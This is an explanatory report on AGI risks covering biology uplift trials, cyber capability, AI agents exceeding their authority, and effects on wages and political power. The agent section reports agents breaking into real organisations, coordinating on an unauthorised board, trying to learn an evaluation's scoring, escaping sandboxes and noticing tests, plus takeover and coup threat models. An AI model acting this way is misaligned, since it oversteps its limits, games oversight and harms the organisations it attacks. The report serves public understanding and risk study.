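Mitre warns that an AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to non-experts, explaining each step of making a weapon and putting it in context. A search engine returns much the same documents however many times a user has tried and failed. A narrow tool, such as a program that designs proteins, may do one step very well but can't help with the next. A general system could look at the user's failed result, suggest what went wrong and change its instructions. It could also combine biology with the chemistry, software and purchasing that a project needs.

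Suppose a project has ten steps and the user has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

A user who can't tell why a step failed will probably repeat the mistake. A mentor could diagnose the failure without knowing any secrets. If the diagnosis makes a second attempt as good as a fresh one, the chance of passing each step rises to 96%, and the chance of completing the project to about 66%.

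Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it. He adds that AI agents may lower this barrier by doing some of the work themselves. An agent can write software or compare suppliers, but it can't yet handle cells in a borrowed laboratory, so measuring how much an AI mentor helps requires tests with people doing the laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

The largest such test is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models'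 safety filters switched off. Nobody received technical instruction, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. AI also seemed to help modestly. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74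 to 2.62. This range makes a very large effect unlikely for the models and users in the trial.

Most specialists had expected higher success rates. Experts and superforecasters in a survey had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. METR (2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards. It adds that the trial directly tested only one danger, novices doing laboratory work, and that it will be much harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons.

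The trial's results contrast sharply with those of a study of written and computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In that study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had only 57 participants. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so many users were evidently not getting the best results from them.

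One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this barrier is lower than it sounds. Novices can learn basic techniques in weeks, although learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial's results partly support this argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected, but almost everyone failed the harder tasks.

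### What has changed since mid-2025

The models in the trial also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one core task. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12/29, or 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, which suggested that poor lab technique was the problem.

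If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised good advice may also have been better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but nobody has run one yet.

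Developers have had to judge their models in the meantime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as able to help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It says the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human expertise. In November, the company reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise with expert teams. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. The passages thezvi quotes mention no comparison group, and over the weeks of the 2025 trial, participants became less confident that AI had helped them.

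These verdicts also depend on the company's own safeguards and reporting. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that lasted 11 months and led the company to downgrade an earlier assessment. It shows that a safeguard can be missing for a long time even at a company that takes the danger seriously, though it doesn't show that any contractor misused the models.

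The cases known so far mostly involve trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that there were five cases, and that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the scientists' intentions are uncertain. It also quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI in such cases amplifies expertise instead of replacing it. This suggests that skilled groups and states are a more immediate danger than complete novices, which is a significant correction to Fearon's account.

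Even if AI became much more helpful, other obstacles would remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Attack and defence on computer networks

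Cyber attacks don't require slow laboratory work, and AI can carry out more of the attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Results on the institute's own cyber tasks were ahead of the trend since 2024.

The institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that the model could carry out such an attack and that it might do so without instructions. The test didn't measure how often the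 model would succeed against a real company whose staff are watching, or with its safeguards on.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Mozilla engineers have used successive Claude models to check the Firefox browser, and say that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Their experience is better evidence than the test on published flaws, because some of those flaws may have been in the model's training data.

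Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 90% of them, independently. If the defenders go first and repair what they find, attackers can expect to find 9 flaws instead of 90. But a hospital that never installs the repairs still has all 100, and attackers may now be able to work out the flaws from the repairs. AI therefore helps well-run organisations most, and could leave poorly maintained ones worse off.

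Defenders have less of an advantage in biology because a vaccine takes longer to test and distribute than a software update. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on new medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

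### AI agents that exceeded their authority

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems as independent actors. Mitre lists them as a security problem because an AGI skilled at programming might escape the system that confines it, act against its operators' intentions and, in the extreme case, resist being turned off. Researchers call this loss of control.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

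The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI discovered only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The developer did not know what its system had done for about a week, and a government hit by such an attack might have spent that time deciding which rival to blame.

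At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

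People disagree about what caused these incidents. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked back the letter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The original explanation is partly right. The models were being tested on hacking, so they were already looking for ways into computers, and better barriers would have kept them away from real ones. But a system that stays within its authority only when a barrier forces it to is still a security problem. Good configuration gives it fewer opportunities to exceed that authority, but someone will eventually make a mistake.

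Training seems to have reduced the tendency. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than most recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a low rate may be too high. If one agent session in 100,000 ended in unauthorised access, a company running 2 million sessions a day would have 20 cases every day.

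Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring would probably catch the most serious behaviour inside the company. It acknowledges limits to this argument, including that covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and may change suddenly as models grow.

The incidents show that agents can coordinate on a large scale, leave their assigned targets and go unnoticed for days, but they include no case of an AI keeping a hostile aim from one task to the next or preventing people from switching it off. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. A system closer to the learning-based definition of AGI would be more worrying, because it could adapt to an unfamiliar network and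 retain what it learned from failed attempts. The people who design its barriers would have to anticipate abilities it developed after testing. The Federation of American Scientists describes how weak oversight could then become a threat in itself, with the poorly supervised system as the attacker.

### Threats that don't wait for AGI

None of the systems in these incidents was an AGI by any demanding definition, but a model can be dangerous in one field while remaining poor at many ordinary jobs. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person a day, yet OpenAI agents broke into a real company.

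Narrow tools can be enough in biology too. The Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such models can be fairly small, so a limit on the largest training runs might not cover them.

The date of AGI is therefore a poor guide to when to prepare for these threats. Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, today's models already include one that its developer treats as able to help with known weapons. Repeated measurement would be more useful. Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 laboratory trial, and METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. It points out that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost.

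Waiting for trial results is reasonable only if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once a model's weights are public or stolen. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

AGI timelines matter more for the dangers that seem to require broad abilities. Designing a new pathogen takes expert judgement that Anthropic's models have so far lacked, and an AI system would have to retain what it learns to evade human control for months. A government that expects AGI by 2030 has a reason to prepare for both dangers now, but it would need to secure its networks and screen orders for synthetic DNA even if it thought AGI would never arrive.

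## What AGI would change in work, wealth and political power

Machines have replaced human labour for centuries without leaving most people idle. Each new machine took over particular tasks and people could learn others, so farm workers moved to factories and later to offices. AGI might prevent such moves. If a system can learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person, employers who create new kinds of jobs have little reason to give them to people who have just lost their old ones.

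Whether people can keep finding new work depends more on how quickly AI systems learn new jobs than on how well they perform now. If engineers had to retrain a system for every new occupation, people could do each new job until the retraining was finished. If that took five years, there might always be enough new work. If a system could learn the job in a few months, it would be ready before many people had retrained for it.

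The economists Korinek and Suh argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that new jobs are made up of old tasks. They divide all work into tiny tasks that never change. Writing prompts for language models, for example, is a recent occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the result and judging it, all of which people could do long before. A machine that could do every small task could therefore do the new job from the first day. Korinek and Suh count keeping track of how the tasks fit together as another task, and today's systems still do this poorly when a job lasts for months.

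### Two accounts of wages

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the total amount of work that existing machines could perform, and L the amount that people could perform. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as

a ≤ K / (K + L).

Suppose machines can do four times as much work as people, which puts the limit at 80% of tasks. If new software suddenly lets machines do 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% doesn't provide enough work for everyone. Some people have to compete with machines, and pay falls to what a machine would cost for the same work. Wages recover only after companies have built enough machines to do nine times as much work as people. At 100%, no amount of investment restores wages, because the machines' share of total capacity, K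 / (K + L), is always less than 1.

Wages can collapse before full automation if software improves faster than companies can build machines. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of AGI within 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as it would if automation continued at its historical pace, but wages collapse. Wages may rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of more complex tasks that only people can do. Societies could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

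Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a less bleak conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do any job with enough computing power. If it takes $30 of computing power to replicate an hour of a designer's work, no employer will pay the designer more than $30 for that hour. But this limit on pay stays above zero, because computing power always has other valuable uses.

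However, wages would stop keeping up with the economy. If human work were at first worth as much as the work computers do, people would earn half of total income. Once computing power had grown 99-fold, they would earn 1%, and almost all the rest would go to the owners of computers.

Restrepo nevertheless shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much by staying. The argument fails if anything other than computing power and human skill is scarce. People in the zone would need land and energy, and data centre operators might outbid them for both.

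The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. Restrepo's guarantee is relative to an economy in which computers do no work, whereas Korinek and Suh's collapse is a fall from the high wages just before full automation. A wage that rose from 100 to 200 and then fell to 130 would fit both. Workers today already benefit from decades of computers and other machines, so Restrepo's guarantee doesn't protect their present pay. It also covers only total pay, and in his model an occupation can lose much of its pay when computers take over its last task.

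If AGI arrives while chips are scarce, companies will automate work gradually as they obtain more of them, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise throughout. If it arrives when chips are already plentiful, whole occupations may lose income at once. An early AGI might therefore be easier on workers than a late one, unless better algorithms quickly reduced the computing power it needs.

### When a tenth of the work still needs people

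In a hypothetical workshop, each product requires ten tasks, and 100 workers, ten on each task, make ten products a day. AI then does nine of the tasks instantly and for free. If the 90 displaced workers all move to the tenth task, the workshop makes 100 products a day, and further improvements to the nine automated tasks won't raise output. If only half of the displaced workers can learn the tenth task, output reaches 55, and if none can, it stays at ten.

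If a share s of the work still needs people, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/s. Suppose AGI does all desk work, as the LEAP panel's definition requires, but people still do the physical work, which makes up 30% of the total. Output could then rise at most about 3.3-fold.

These limits are exact only if nothing can stand in for the missing work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more flexible model in which plenty of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with unlimited free ingredients but few cooks might serve more salads. With equally important tasks, the largest possible gain in their model is

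(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. At σ = 0 the formula gives the tenfold limit for s = 10%. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 100-fold, so the size of the gain depends heavily on a number that economists can only estimate.

If AGI takes over the last 10% too, human labour no longer limits output. In Restrepo's model, output then grows as fast as computing power. But the workshop's employees also lose their bargaining power. While one task still needed them, everything depended on their work, which was the reason to pay them well.

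Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only after the last of these "weak links" is gone. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth in their simulation reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the simulation become infinite around 2060. These figures are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

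When one remaining task holds up everything else, anyone who automates it can earn a fortune, and an AGI could work on automating it. Some bottlenecks would remain, because crops take months to grow and many countries will want human judges. The bottleneck argument is therefore a strong reason not to expect sudden riches from AI that excels only at software, but a much weaker reason not to expect them from an AGI that can do every task.

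AI could cause harm before it can do every task, so the dangers may arrive before most of the wealth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system.

### What firms and workers report so far

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Between 19 October and 1 November 2026, 24.2% said yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share was between 17% and 20% from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. In that earlier period, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans made at the start of 2025 also matched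 later use.

Longer comparisons are unreliable because the survey question has changed twice, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and much of that rise probably came from the broader question. Since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", as an order from President Trump requires. The share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, although nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

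Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who is surveyed and how the responses are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives more weight to firms with more employees, while *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The highest figure, 86%, comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

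| Who or what the survey counted | Period | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | October–November 2026 | 24% | IBTimes UK |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Six-survey average to October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
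| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

AI is widely used but has not yet had large effects. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Those executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some.

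Many of those owners did report saving time, and the workshop example suggests why this may add little to total output. If writing code is 40% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part five times as fast, a company releases only about 1.5 times as many programs, because design, testing and approval take as long as before. Similarly, Anthropic's staff report far larger gains in their own productivity than in the pace at which the company's models improve.

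Young workers may feel the effects first, because they often do the simpler tasks. Mynavi News' *過去1年間でAIの雇用への影響が深刻化* (2026) reports a survey by BSI, the British standards body, in which 49% of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries said that openings for junior staff had already fallen. But 53% also said that AI served as a justification for measures such as job cuts and hiring freezes, so some firms may be blaming it for decisions they would have made anyway. Comparing payroll records for young people in jobs that are and aren't exposed to AI gives better evidence than managers' opinions, though a hiring slump in the technology industry would look much the same in those records.

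None of this can test a claim about AGI, because no system in these surveys can learn an unfamiliar job and keep improving at it for months. A stable labour market doesn't refute Korinek and Suh either, since in their model automation can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. Watching new occupations would be more informative. If companies regularly gave newly created jobs to AI before people could learn them, displaced workers would be losing the new occupations that absorbed them in the past.

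### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". This matters politically because people could then gain little by going on strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. This dependence is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, where rulers who don't need to tax their people can more easily ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

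Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue. If half the workforce stops working, the government loses 40% of its income and has to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies have replaced most of that revenue and wages supply only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%.

Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway has remained a democracy, though it was already one when it found oil. Pensioners keep their votes and influence without working. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army, and its pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. AGI could remove both safeguards by replacing police, soldiers and other workers.

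### Seizing power with fewer people

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk. If each of 300 plotters has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If AI can do most of the work and only ten people need to know, that chance rises to about 90%. A head of government might order AI systems to obey nobody else, or a developer might secretly train them to be loyal to one person.

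A coup using AI would face considerable obstacles. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and rival companies, courts and military units might have capable AI of their own. Developers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders, which might make a coup harder than it is with soldiers who can be frightened into obeying. That protection works only if outsiders can check what the developers have done. The plotters would also risk losing control of the AI, because with so few people involved, hardly anyone could stop it if it pursued its own aims.

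Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody plots to take it. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that wait for human approval, then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Citizens would earn a shrinking share of income and be less able to resist. Wages now make up about 60% of American economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so what firms produce largely follows what people want. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

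Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and regulation. This criticism is fair for the early stages, when employers and governments still need people, but weaker for later ones, because surveillance and automated police could take away the means of resisting. People would therefore have to secure their position while their work still gives them leverage.

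Restrepo suggests either treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns, or paying everyone an income. A government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate property, so shares in the computers would probably protect people better than an income would. Neither would help much against rulers who no longer respected the law.

### Unrest before AGI arrives

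The expectation of AGI could by itself destabilise a country. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that happens because people think AGI is near. He compares it to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Families might stop paying for degrees, and firms might stop training juniors for work that AI can't do yet.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%. Both figures are small, but they suggest that large job losses would surprise workers, and anger is most likely to turn against a government when the losses are unexpected.

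In the long term, AGI could instead make states more stable internally. A government that could predict protests and rely on automated police might be very hard to overthrow, however badly it treated people. This prospect could also speed up the race between states, since leaders who fear their own population would have a second reason to want AGI first. Other governments would then have to deal with a nuclear-armed state whose rulers could take dangerous risks abroad with little fear of their own citizens.

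### Health and science

The strongest case for accepting these risks is that AGI might do a great deal of good research. In Restrepo's model, the number of human researchers limits scientific progress today, and AGI would lift that limit. Growth would then be

g × (1 + 1/β),

where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows 20% a year and β is 2, the economy grows 30% a year, compared with 20% if AI does no science. That is enormous by historical standards, but Restrepo sees no runaway explosion unless computing power itself explodes. He also concludes that science should get priority for scarce computing power early on, because discoveries make all later work more productive.

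Clinical trials could limit how much AI speeds up the development of new drugs. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials in patients. Even if the research were instant, the trials would still take six years. AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test. If 30% of drugs passed their trials instead of 10%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments.

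Patients might also get better care from existing medicine. Restrepo asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Ordinary people could gain most in health, since new treatments are often cheap to copy once discovered. But someone would still have to pay for the treatments, and a government that didn't depend on healthy workers and soldiers would have less reason to.
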